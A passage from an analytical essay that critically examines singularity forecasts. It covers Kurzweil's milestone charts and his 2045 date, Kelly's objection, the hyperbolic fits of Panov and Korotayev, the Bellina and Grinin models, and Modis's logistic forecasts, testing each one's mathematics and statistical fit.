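Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot. He said his chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He said a forecaster should plot the rate of change on a linear time axis, as he had done elsewhere in the book for how long inventions such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use.

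He was right about the plot, but the reply means the chart has no value as a countdown. It also highlights a conflict between the chart and his own rule that the rate of change doubles every decade. Suppose a major shift took three years in 2001. Under the rule, it would have taken about 3,000 years in 1901, yet in his essay, shifts around the year 1000 took only a century or two. The doubling every decade can only be recent, and the chart's pattern is a hyperbola rather than this doubling, as Korotayev points out.

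If we extend the rule forwards from the same starting point, major shifts would be about seven weeks apart in 2045 and a day apart only around 2100. Shifts every seven weeks would be extraordinarily fast, but 2045 is not a special date in this calculation.

Critics also confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make another twenty years of progress, at the rate of 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and then the same again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess keeps halving the time. After fifteen cycles and about 27 years, the world goes through a twentieth century's worth of change every eight hours, which he considers absurd and attributes to exponential growth. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the successive blocks of progress take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, shrinking by less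 each time, and the world doesn't reach Bess's eight-hour pace until about 2145. His repeated halving describes hyperbolic growth, though Kurzweil's wording makes the mistake easy to make.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is based on computing power. It appears in *The Singularity Is Near* more than a hundred pages after the charts, in a chapter on matching the computing power of the brain, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". A question-and-answer page for the book says he chose 2045 because the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

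In his essay, Kurzweil estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each making 200 calculations a second. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one brain and 2 × 10²⁶ for ten billion brains. If $1,000 bought the larger amount of computing power and the world spent a trillion dollars on computers in a year, that year's new machines would have a billion times the raw power of all human brains. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy this much around 2049 in the essay, and moved the date to the mid-2040s in the book.

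The date depends little on the estimate of the brain's power, which is the obvious target for criticism. Computing power grows so fast in the essay's formula that an error of a factor of a thousand in the estimate moves the date by only six or seven years.

The pace of that growth matters far more. In the formula, computing power per dollar doubles faster and faster. If it instead doubled every year from 2000, $1,000 would buy the power of all human brains in about 2056. If it grew a hundredfold per decade, the slower pace that Schmidhuber later gave, $1,000 would not buy that much until about 2085.

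The threshold is also a choice. By the essay's formula, a trillion dollars buys as much computing power as all human brains in about 2027, a million times as much in the early 2040s and a billion times as much in about 2049. Kurzweil thought a billion times as much would profoundly change human capability, and it may well, but he could have said the same of a million times as much.

Kurzweil has always said that human-level AI requires more than powerful hardware. In the book, he predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, largely from scanning the brain, and machines that could pass for human in conversation by the end of that decade. He also expected neuroscientists to understand every brain region in detail within two decades. They still don't, although AI developers have made great progress without that understanding. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity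 Is Nearer*, he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

### Is the singularity always near?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a more general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). He argued that Drum's extended chart would have looked much the same if drawn at almost any time in history. In his example, Benjamin Franklin draws the chart in 1800 and finds the singularity happening right then. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on who drew the chart. Kelly reposted the essay in 2026 because he thought people were still mistaking an illusion for an event.

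About exponentials he is right, for the same reason that they have no "knee". If a quantity doubles every D years, then waiting s years simply multiplies it by a constant:

2^((t+s)/D) = 2^(s/D) × 2^(t/D).

Rescaling the vertical axis cancels out the constant. Kelly shows this with drawings by Philip Winston. The first has a nearly vertical rise thirty years ahead. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, that steep part flattens out and a new one appears at the end.

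Kelly is also right that any such straight line plotted against time before the present always ends "now", as Drum's extension showed. Drawing the chart from Franklin's time, two centuries earlier, would hardly move the older points, since 200 years is negligible compared with the age of the first mammals.

His argument doesn't rule out 2045, though, because an exponential still crosses any fixed threshold on a definite date. People who extrapolated the same steady trend in computing power in 1990 and in 2005 would agree on when $1,000 will buy 2 × 10²⁶ calculations a second, and that date would be fifteen years closer in 2005. They might still disagree about whether anything important will happen then.

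It also does not refute a hyperbola with a fixed end date. Suppose the milestone rate follows a hyperbola that ends in 2045. The rate always doubles in half the time remaining, so an observer in 1800 would measure a doubling time of about 122 years, an observer in 1900 about 72, and an observer in 2000 about 22. Each could add twice that figure to the current year and get 2045. If the rate grew exponentially instead, all three would measure the same doubling time, and there would be no end date to calculate.

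Franklin's chart would look different too. His most recent intervals would still be long, because 245 years remained, and his line would level off as it neared 1800. The averaged milestones on Kurzweil's fourth chart show a hint of this. Measured from 2000, the interval after the invention of zero in India is 63 per cent of the milestone's age, and the interval after the Renaissance is 58 per cent. Measured from 1800, they are 73 and 93 per cent. This moves the points up towards the diagonal, as we would expect if the end date is some way after 1800.

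This only works if Franklin uses a list made two centuries later. In his own list, he would probably have included the hot-air balloon, the lightning rod and several other recent inventions, and the short intervals between them would have straightened the line again. Kelly's objection is therefore about how people choose milestones, a problem that Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 also illustrates. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by estimating the end date from the intervals themselves, as Korotayev does with the milestones on Kurzweil's chart.

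## Panov and Korotayev: a hyperbola that ends in the late 2020s

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, plotted the rate of milestones, whereas Kurzweil plotted the intervals between them. Panov presented the result at a Moscow seminar in November 2003. Plotting rates is a small change, but it makes an end date easier to look for, because the end date is when the rising curve becomes vertical.

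Panov had his own list of 20 "biospheric revolutions". It starts with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and continues through the end of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, farming, cities, steam power and the information revolution of 1950 to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He numbered them from 0 and supposed that the nth revolution comes

T/αⁿ

years before the end date, where T is 4 billion years and α (alpha) is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before. His data gave α = 2.67 and an end date of 2004, the year after the seminar.

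Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, also applied the rule backwards and estimated that 5 to 7 billion years of chemical evolution came before the first living things. (Multiplying 4 billion years by 2.67 gives 10.7 billion, which leaves about 6.7 billion for the phase before life.) Because the Earth is only about 4.6 billion years old, he looked to the wider Galaxy for the origin of life.

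### Korotayev's two fits

Korotayev took over Panov's rates but fitted them differently. He let x stand for the time left until the end date t*, so that x = t* − t, and fitted

rate = C/x^β.

For each trial end date, he found the best values of C and β (beta), and he kept the end date that gave the closest fit. The curve is a hyperbola if β is 1, but he didn't assume that β would be 1.

Korotayev began with the milestones behind Kurzweil's fourth chart, which Modis had compiled, and, like Kurzweil, left out the Big Bang. He also found a misprint in the popular version of Modis's list, which puts agriculture 19,200 years ago. That date belongs to techniques for starting fire, and agriculture should be at 11,000 years ago. He then repeated the analysis with Panov's list.

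| List | Milestones | Best fit | End date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's, as used by Kurzweil | 27 | 2.054/x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's | 20 | 1.886/x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² (R squared) is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev dropped them, which leaves

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t) and rate = 1.886/(2027 − t).

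With C at about 2, turning points come about once a century when the singularity is 200 years away, once a millennium when it is 2,000 years away, and once every billion years when it is 2 billion years away.

The doubling time in this record keeps shrinking, so the growth is faster than the exponential Kurzweil described. In Modis's list, the first complex cells appeared 2 billion years after the origin of life 4 billion years ago, and the next milestone came 1 billion years later, so the rate took 2 billion years to double. Modern physics came 125 years after the Industrial Revolution, and the next milestone came 50 years later, so the rate more than doubled in 125 years. When Korotayev plotted the best-fitting exponential on log-log axes, it curved well away from the points, while the hyperbola ran straight through them.

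### December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the formula for Modis's list is a little over two years from its end date and gives about one turning point a year. The formula for Panov's list ends in 2027. If that means 1 January, the formula has 31 days left and gives about 22 turning points a year, rising to nearly two a day on New Year's Eve. If it means the middle of the year, the formula gives about three a year at the start of December.

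Each formula also gives the date of the next turning point from the date of the last. Starting from the Internet in 1995, the first formula puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Starting from 1991, the second puts them in 2010, 2019, 2023, 2025, and March and August 2026. A generous reader might find events that fit the earlier dates, but each turning point is supposed to be as important as farming or steam power, and people would easily notice two of those within six months.

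### How a list can make its own hyperbola

Suppose someone compiles a list of events in year T, and each event is q times as old as the one before it, with q less than 1. If the events are 3,200, 1,600, 800 and 400 years old, for example, q is one half. Events on such a list are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of years before T.

An event of age a is followed by one of age qa, so the interval between them is (1 − q)a. The rate is one divided by this. Since a is the same thing as T − t, we get

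rate = C/(T − t), with C = 1/(1 − q).

This is Korotayev's formula, and its end date is the date of compilation. The derivation uses no facts about evolution or technology.

The value of C measures how finely the compiler divided the past. For Modis's list, 2.054 gives q = 0.51, so each event is about half as old as the one before. This calculation depends on the date given to each rate, because a rate describes a whole interval and one could date it to the beginning, middle or end. Korotayev used the beginning, so the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991 has no point of its own on his charts and is used only to work out the rate for 1950.

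If q is one half, C is 2 for rates dated to the beginning of the interval, 1.5 for the middle and 1 for the end. The general formulas for the middle and the end are (1 + q)/(2(1 − q)) and q/(1 − q). In a footnote, Korotayev reports that Alexey Fomin, who worked on Panov's series, dated the rates to the middle and found C nearer to 1 than to 2. If 2.054 were a mid-interval value, each event would be about three fifths as old as the one before it.

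Dropping the exponents also has a larger effect on older events. x^1.01 is only slightly larger than x when x is 77 years, but 25 per cent larger when x is 4 billion years. With the exponent restored, the effective C for Panov's list is about 1.5 at the origin of life and 1.8 in 1950. Each event is then between 34 and 45 per cent as old as the one before, which is consistent with the 37 per cent implied by Panov's own α. "Half as old" is therefore only a rough description of Panov's list, though it fits Modis's well.

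The best end dates are 2029 and 2027, though, when the lists date from around 2000 and 2003. Do those extra 25 or 30 years tell us something about history? One way to find out is to impose other end dates on Modis's 27 milestones and see how much worse the fit becomes. With the exponent held at 1, the results are:

| End date | R² |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2045 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 0.9981 |

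2029 fits best, but only by a tiny margin. If we treat the misses as independent, a conventional 95 per cent range for the end date runs from the early 2000s to about 2060. That range includes both Kurzweil's 2045 and a date only a few years after Modis made the list.

Even the small preference for 2029 depends on one milestone. Modis's last entry, which combines the Internet and the human genome, is dated 1995, 45 years after the previous entry. A hyperbola that ends in 2000 can't easily fit such a long gap so close to its end. Without that entry, the best-fitting end date moves back to the early 2000s, so the forecast of 2029 comes largely from a decision about which events between 1950 and 1995 count as milestones.

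### What 0.999 is worth

An R² of 0.999 is much less remarkable here than it would be in most of social science, because the rates on Modis's list differ by a factor of more than 100 million. The calculation uses logarithms of the rates, and R² compares the curve's errors with that range. The curve is typically off by about a fifth, but even if it were typically off by a factor of two, R² would still be about 0.985.

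The events also don't need much order to get a high score. A hyperbola fitted to 27 dates scattered at random along a logarithmic time scale from the Milky Way to the Internet would typically have an R² of about 0.97. The real list scores higher, so its events are more evenly spaced than random ones. But averaging other people's lists, as Modis did, evens out the spacing. We can't tell from R² whether the events belong on the list or whether the pattern will continue.

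In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) fitted a hyperbola to events in the universe after the Big Bang, when change was slowing down. The rate of change falls in inverse proportion to the time since the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. He finds a "perfect symmetry" between this slowing and the speed-up of life on Earth. But the derivation above also works in reverse, so a chronology that lists the same number of events for each tenfold increase in the age of the universe will produce a falling hyperbola that starts at the Big Bang. The more tenfold increases the chronology covers, the closer R² gets to 1.

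### Two lists that agree

Two independent lists gave nearly the same equation, which is a better argument for Korotayev than the closeness of either fit. He writes that this agreement changed his mind. At first he had serious doubts about both lists, as he expects most historians would, and complaints about many of the events and dates.

The two lists seem to be independent. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources in English, while Panov worked in Moscow, and 27 of his 30 references were in Russian, nine of them translations. They shared no sources, and neither knew about the other's work. Modis lists ten events between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov lists seven, and few of them match. Neither had fitted this equation to his list.

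This rules out copying and makes it unlikely that one eccentric choice of events produced the curve, but a shared habit could still explain it. If two people each spread 20 or 30 events evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the time from the first life to the 1990s, they will get exponents near 1 whatever the events are. Their end dates will also be similar if they work within a few years of each other, as Modis and Panov did. To tell whether the pattern comes from history or from this habit, one would want a list compiled long ago, say in 1900, whose intervals still pointed to the 2020s.

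Korotayev also offers population growth as a cause of the acceleration. Fomin calculated that the world's population grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 2.8 from one of Panov's human revolutions to the next, and that the intervals between them shrank by about the same factor. If more people means more inventors, a population 2.7 times as large should reach its next revolution in 1/2.7 of the time. The argument is reasonable for farming and steam engines, but inventors can't explain the spacing of the earlier events.

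### New things from old ones

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto explain the hyperbola differently in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025). They assume that new things arise from combinations of existing things. They take this idea from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who calls everything one step away from the present the "adjacent possible".

The number of combinations grows very quickly. From three things one can make seven selections: each thing alone, three pairs and all three together. From ten things one can make 1,023, and from M things 2^M − 1. Large combinations are harder to bring off, so the model gives a combination of i things a weight of αⁱ. (This α lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with Panov's.) The weights add up to (1 + α)^M − 1. When M is large the −1 hardly matters, and the speed at which new things appear is

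M′ = ν(1 + α)^M,

where ν (nu) sets the time scale.

Each new thing therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + α. A higher rate brings the next new thing sooner, which raises the rate again. If ρ (rho) is the rate, then ρ′ = βρ², where β is now the natural logarithm of 1 + α. The solution is a hyperbola with C = 1/β. Bellina and colleagues fitted α to the same two lists and got 0.670 for Modis's and 0.837 for Panov's, which give C values of 1.95 and 1.64.

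The equation above treats time as continuous, and it becomes infinite at a finite date. If time passes in steps instead, the total stays finite at every step. In the simplest case, every combination succeeds at each step. Starting from one thing, the totals are then 1, 2, 5, 36 and about 69 billion. The next total is far too long to write out, but it is still finite. The continuous version of the same rule, also starting from one thing, becomes infinite after exactly one step.

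Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity is a product of the continuous equation and that real systems, which are finite and change in discrete steps, don't have one. They seem right that nothing real becomes infinite, but judging by the fifth total in the example, change could still become very fast.

Their forecast has a further difficulty. They calculate each interval between milestones as 1/(1 + β), or 0.66, times the one before. The last interval was 45 years, so the next two are 30 and 20 years, which puts the next milestones in 2045 and 2065. Their continuous formula for the same list becomes infinite in about 2058, with an error of 18 years either way, so they present the 2065 milestone as lying beyond the singularity. But intervals that shrink by a constant ratio have a finite sum, so these milestones also converge on a date. The intervals from 30 years onward add up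 to 30/(1 − 0.66), or about 88 years, which puts that date in about 2103. To avoid an end date, the model needs steps of a fixed length, such as a year.

All of these dates are also 20 years too late. Modis counted his "years ago" from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count them from 2020, which moves the Internet to 2015. With the correct starting point, the next milestones fall in 2025 and 2045, the continuous formula ends in about 2038, and the series of intervals converges in about 2083.

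Bellina and colleagues get an end date of 2016, give or take three years, for Panov's list, which has calendar dates for its recent events. Panov got 2004 and Korotayev got 2027 from the same 20 events. Bellina and colleagues say that a reliable date is almost impossible to estimate, and the spread of these three dates supports that view.

Bellina and colleagues also object to Korotayev's comparison with population growth. He is encouraged by the similarity between his formulas and the one that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which also ends in the 2020s. But the population hyperbola describes the number of people, while the milestone hyperbola describes only the rate at which milestones arrive. Bellina and colleagues think these are different processes, the first driven by pairs of people and the second by combinations of every size. Korotayev acknowledges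 the mathematical difference in an appendix, and uses Fomin's ratio to derive one formula from the other.

### A turning point, then slower change

Korotayev found a formula that becomes infinite in 2029, but he doesn't believe this will actually happen. World population followed a hyperbola for centuries, then departed from it in the early 1970s, several decades before the curve would have become infinite. He expects the milestones to pass a similar turning point, followed by a long slowdown that he thinks has already begun.

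Korotayev and LePoire note in *The Singularity in Big History* that researchers still debate whether change will then speed up further, slow down, level off or collapse. LePoire has suggested that it could slow down because of costlier energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the need to spend more on protecting the environment.

The hyperbola can't continue, but the formula alone doesn't show that change will slow. Once the hyperbola breaks, the rate could level off at one milestone every few decades or keep rising exponentially. Korotayev's case for a slowdown depends on population and on studies of economic growth and innovation. The milestones themselves show no slowdown. By the formula for Modis's list, the interval after 1950 should be about 38 years. It was 45 years, well within the usual scatter. In Panov's list it was 41 years, almost exactly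 as the formula predicts.

Korotayev now writes that the acceleration lasted only until the early 1970s. If so, the last interval on each list partly covers a period of slower change, yet it still fits the accelerating curve. A lack of great milestones after the 1990s would be clearer evidence of a slowdown, but people will need some decades to agree on whether there were any.

### The Grinins' production revolutions

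Both lists include asteroids and religions as well as inventions. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, apply the same method to technology alone. They divide its history into four "production principles", or basic ways of producing things. The last three begin with the agrarian, industrial and cybernetic production revolutions.

| Production principle | Dates | Length |
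|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 38,000–8000 BC | 30,000 years |
| Craft-agrarian | 8000 BC–AD 1430 | 9,400 years |
| Trade-industrial | 1430–1955 | 525 years |
| Scientific-cybernetic | 1955–2090 (forecast) | 135 years |

An earlier version of the article has "40,000 BCE" in its title, but the chronology starts 40,000 years ago, which is about 38,000 BC. The date of 1430 is early for an industrial revolution because it refers to a first phase of watermills, mechanised mining, ocean navigation and colonial trade. The steam engine arrives in the third phase, from 1730 to 1830.

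Each production principle has six phases, from the first appearance of new methods in a few places to the inventions that prepare the next revolution. The start of each of the 24 phases counts as a milestone. The phases don't get steadily shorter. The last hunter-gatherer phase lasted 1,500 years, and the first agrarian phase lasted 2,700. The phase from 1929 to 1955 lasted 26 years, and the next 40. Grinin and colleagues regard these reversals as part of the cycle, in which bursts of invention alternate with periods when people improve and spread existing technology.

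When they fit a hyperbola to the phases that had already ended, they get 1.55/(2018 − t), with the exponent again rounded to 1. They acknowledge that this end date had passed before the article came out. When they add forecasts for the current phase and the next three, they get 3.32/(2106 − t). Both fits have an R² of 0.98, although their end dates are 88 years apart.

The forecasts come from the proportions of the earlier cycles. The first phase takes up about 31 per cent of a production principle on average. The first cybernetic phase lasted 40 years, from 1955 to 1995, so the whole cycle should last about 130 years and end in the mid-2080s, though they give 2090. They assign lengths of 35, 25, 15 and 10 years to the phases in between, and then draw the curve through those lengths. The date of 2106 therefore follows mainly from assuming that the fourth cycle will be a shortened copy of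 the other three.

In this scheme, technological progress has been slow since the 1990s and will stay slow until the mid-2030s or about 2040, although many people would count the arrival of chatbots in late 2022 as a sign of fast progress. Medicine then leads a new acceleration, alongside biotechnology, robotics and related fields. Grinin and colleagues expect ageing populations to drive it, because older people want better treatment, economies short of workers need them to stay healthy, and pension funds have money to invest. They expect the same ageing to slow progress in the late twenty-first and early twenty-second centuries, around the hyperbola's end date of 2106, because older societies are more conservative about what they adopt.

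Korotayev is an author of both forecasts, but they differ on the slowdown since the 1970s. His 2018 article treats it as the start of a long decline in the pace of change, while his article with the Grinins treats it as a lull before the pace picks up again. If the medical breakthrough hasn't begun by the 2040s, the fourth cycle won't have the proportions of the other three, and there will no longer be a reason to prefer 2106.

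## Theodore Modis: milestones that will come further apart

Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, compiled the milestones on Kurzweil's fourth chart and reads them as evidence against a singularity. When he first published them, he concluded that change was already about as fast as it would ever be and that future milestones would come further and further apart.

### How the 2002 forecast works

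In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) pooled 302 dated events from thirteen lists. He sorted them into time bins that get wider towards the past, choosing the widths so that each bin caught one cluster of events. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone. The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both dated 1995. Bins that widen in this way help create the even logarithmic spacing that produces a hyperbola.

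Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He admitted that nobody has a satisfactory definition of complexity or a practical way to measure it, so he started from importance:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone.

On this definition, a milestone is more important if it changes more, or if the world then stays as it is for longer. Modis assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, since he had kept only the greatest ones. If I is their common importance, then

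complexity added = I / interval.

With I set to 1, this equals the milestone rate. The cluster around 1950 (nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor) came 45 years before the Internet, so its complexity is 1/45, or 0.022. The origin of life came 1.8 billion years before the next milestone, so its complexity is about forty million times smaller. The Internet has no value until another milestone follows it, so the 28 milestones give only 27 values.

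He fitted two curves to these measurements. In both of them x is the milestone's number on the list, from 1 to 28, and not its date:

exponential: complexity = e^(ax + b)

logistic: complexity = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

The second formula gives the slope of an S-curve, and this slope is bell-shaped with its peak at x₀. M is the ceiling on total complexity, and α sets how steep the S-curve is.

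Modis's "exponential" growth is exponential in the number of milestones, not in calendar time. If each milestone adds a fixed multiple of the complexity that the last one added, then each interval between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the intervals have a finite sum. In his fit the fraction is 0.47. The first interval after 1995 is 13.4 years, and all the intervals together total about 25 years. In calendar time this growth is a hyperbola that ends in about 2020. (Modis counted from 2000 and got 2026.) He found the result absurd, because people born in the mid-1940s would live to see all the change that could ever happen.

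Here are the two sets of forecasts, with the time since the previous milestone in brackets:

| Milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 (38 years) | 2009 (14 years) |
| 30 | 2078 (45 years) | 2015 (6 years) |
| 31 | 2146 (68 years) | 2018 (3 years) |
| 32 | 2270 (124 years) | 2020 (2 years) |
| 33 | 2515 (245 years) | 2021 (1 year) |

These dates come from his later papers, which count from 1995. The 2002 article counts from 2000 and gives 2038, 2083 and 2152 as the first three logistic dates.

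The article's table lists ten future milestones, and the last interval is 10,800 years. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the future intervals roughly mirror the past ones. Modis applies this symmetry to the whole life of the universe and concludes that it is about halfway through, with another 15 billion years to go. Anyone who doubts that the date of the Internet can help predict the end of the universe also has reason to doubt the symmetry.

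### One interval decides between the curves

The logistic curve fitted better than the exponential. Modis measured the misfit with chi-square, which divides each error by its error bar, squares the results and adds them up. He got 20.2 for the logistic and 28.3 for the exponential, and converted these into confidence levels of 70 and 30 per cent. Each level is how often random errors would produce a misfit at least that large if the curve were exactly right, not the probability that the curve is true. At about 30 per cent, the exponential also passes the test.

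The peak of the bell falls at milestone 27.89, which Modis converts to 1990. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he puts the S-curve at 50.1 per cent of its ceiling in 1990. All 27 measurements therefore lie on the rising side of the bell, so the falling side comes only from the formula.

The two curves stay close together until the last measurement. For the interval after 1950, the exponential gives 29 years and the logistic 42, while the interval in the list is 45. A milestone in the late 1970s, such as the personal computer, would have made the exponential almost exactly right. The error bar on this point matters a great deal, but Modis could not calculate one because he had only one entry per milestone for the twentieth century. He "arbitrarily" gave points with a single entry the average error of the others.

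The choice of fitting method matters too. An ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of the 27 intervals, with equal weight for each, has the same coefficients as Modis's exponential. A logistic fitted in the same way has a squared error only about 5 per cent smaller than the exponential's, and its peak moves from milestone 27.9 to 28.8. The next milestone then falls in about 2023 instead of 2033. Modis later chose 2023 for AI, but the match is weak support for the forecast, since a change in weighting moves it by ten years.

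A back-test is more damaging. If the list stops at the Renaissance, which Modis dates to 1461, the last two intervals are 997 and 901 years, nearly equal, like the 50 and 45 years that end the full list. The equal-weight fit again favours the logistic, by a slightly wider margin than on the full list, and puts the next milestone about 580 years later, around 2040. The Industrial Revolution actually came after 316 years, and modern physics 123 years after that.

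Modis had noticed such pauses himself. He found seven smaller S-curves inside the large one, each a spurt of closely spaced milestones followed by a stretch in which they come at fairly regular intervals. The seventh spurt began with the Renaissance and ended with modern physics, so the twentieth century was one of the regular stretches. Each of the six earlier stretches ended in a new spurt. Modis expected milestones to become less frequent after this one because he thought the large curve had reached its peak, a judgment that again depends on the 45 years before the Internet.

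For independent support, Modis fitted his curve to the engineer Richard Coren's list of 13 events and got a peak in about 1860. He called the agreement with his own peak of 1990 exceptionally good, considering how few events Coren had, but also fortuitous. A peak in 1860 would mean that change began to slow before electric light, aeroplanes and antibiotics.

Modis assumes that all milestones are equally important, and a small departure from this assumption would change the result. If the milestone of 1950 were 1.6 times as important as the average one, its complexity would rise to 1.6/45, which would put it on the exponential curve. That is easy to believe, because the cluster contains nuclear energy, DNA, the transistor, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, and by Modis's own rule, the importance of a milestone made up of several events is the sum of theirs. In *The Rise and Possible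 Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) defends the assumption as a simplification, arguing that each milestone changed later human development enough to make them all "broadly comparable in civilizational weight". That may be true, but broadly comparable milestones could still differ in importance by a factor of 1.6.

### Waiting for milestone 29

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) conceded that the better fit and the position of the last point were "weak arguments". He put more trust in the forecasts, which differed enough for people to check them within a few years. The exponential predicted a milestone in 2009, but in 2012 he could see no obvious candidate. He didn't think people had overlooked one, since they had recognised the Internet's significance as it spread and nuclear energy's long before anyone produced it.

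In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (2020), Modis wrote that three milestones should have appeared by then if the exponential forecast were right, but none had. By 2022, five should have appeared, and he took their absence as confirmation that complexity was about to decline.

The missing milestones are evidence against a hyperbola that ends in about 2020. They are weaker evidence than the count of five suggests, because a delay in the first would also delay the other four, and Modis said in 2012 that the exponential's end date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

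They also don't rule out a milestone rate that grows exponentially in calendar time. If the rate doubles every century and produced exactly one milestone between 1950 and 1995, the next is due in about 2029. If it doubles every half-century, the next is due in about 2022. Modis compared an S-curve with a hyperbola but did not try an exponential, which lies between them.

Chatbots then arrived, and Modis dates AI to 2023, which is 14 years after the date forecast by the exponential and 10 years before the date forecast by the logistic. The wait was 28 years, compared with 38 in the logistic forecast and 14 in the exponential one, so the logistic was closer in proportion. Modis had also suggested AI as part of the 2033 milestone, but grouped it with robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars.

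The new milestone came after a shorter wait than the last one. In the table Modis published in 2026, the most recent intervals are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Modis describes this as a recent slowing of the compression, but the interval stayed the same once and then shrank by more than a third. This doesn't refute the 2002 curve, which allowed for one more short interval before the intervals began to lengthen.

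### The new list

For the 2025 study, Modis started again with the domestication of fire, 700,000 years ago, and distilled 14 milestones from 128 events. He reused Sagan's calendar, the biochemist Boyer's list and the list he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates, John Walker and Peter Ratcliffe, and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions.

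The new list has more events from the twentieth century, which the old one badly needed, but it isn't much more independent. The scientists named events missing from a finished list and did not choose the rest of it, and ChatGPT learned its history from other people's writing.

The new curve peaks at milestone 13.75, between the Internet (number 13) and AI (number 14). The calculation that gave 1990 for the old peak puts the new one at 2016, 26 years later. Coren's peak of 1860 also fell between the last two events on his list, printing and the computer. In all three fits, change is fastest just before the list ends. Modis may really be living at the peak, but his method might well give the same result for anyone whose last interval is a little longer than the trend.

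The study has two main robustness checks. In the first, Modis repeated the fit with only the 56 "major" events, those that appear at least twice in the data. The next two milestones fall in 2052 and 2092 when all the events are used, and in 2050 and 2085 when only the major ones are. But the major events largely determine the dates of the clusters in both versions, as he points out, so the results were bound to be close.

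The second check is to leave out several of the milestones before the Renaissance. This would hardly change the curve, because it depends on the later ones. One could drop the Big Bang, the Milky Way and everything else before humans from the old list. This answers people who object to mixing galaxies with the Internet, but it also means that the case for a peak rests on half a dozen milestones.

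The R² of 0.985 overstates how good the new fit is. Modis calculated it on the raw complexities, which for the first eight milestones are close to zero compared with the latest ones. The score therefore mostly measures how well a curve with three adjustable constants fits the remaining five points. He reported no exponential fit for comparison this time. An exponential fitted to the same thirteen intervals would put the next milestone before 2030.

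The date of the new milestone is also open to question. Its full title in Modis's table is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". Modis had once dismissed the suggestion that Facebook belonged on the list, but he now includes social media with a date of 2023. He says he dates a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects. Social networks had hundreds of millions of users by 2009, the year a milestone was due on the exponential curve.

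In the 2026 paper, Modis still forecasts the next milestone for about 2050 and suggests it could be a cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He claims less for the method, which he now calls "primarily a heuristic indicator". On his curve, the interval between AI and the next milestone is 27 to 29 years, about the same as the interval before AI. The first clearly longer interval ends between 2085 and 2092, so nobody will be able to confirm that milestones are coming further apart until late in the century. Two great milestones in the 2030s, however, would be strong evidence against Modis's forecast.

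### How his other S-curves have done

Modis would expect a slowdown even without the milestones. He thinks all natural growth follows S-curves, and that anything that looks exponential is at an early stage. Kurzweil's argument relies on chains of S-curves, but Modis replies that the chain itself fits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves, and the spread of railways in Italy, which came in three.

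Modis's work on population shows how hard it is to find the larger curve's ceiling in advance. An S-curve fitted to the figures since 1950 has a ceiling not far above 9 billion people. One fitted to the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1,750 billion, which he says could be wrong by up to 75 per cent.

Some of his forecasts have been accurate. Using data up to 1988, when many people feared that AIDS would spread without limit, he predicted that it would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the United States. The figures for the next ten years supported his prediction.

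Some of Modis's forecasts have failed because he set the ceiling too low. In 2012 he repeated a forecast that Internet use had peaked in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would level off at 33 per cent within ten years. He allowed for another wave of growth after a lull of about a decade, but there was no lull, and more than two-thirds of the world's people are now online. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. His latest example had about 3 billion, and by 2021 Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion. The same mistake would matter most for his forecast of the milestones.

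### Coffee, cream and entropy

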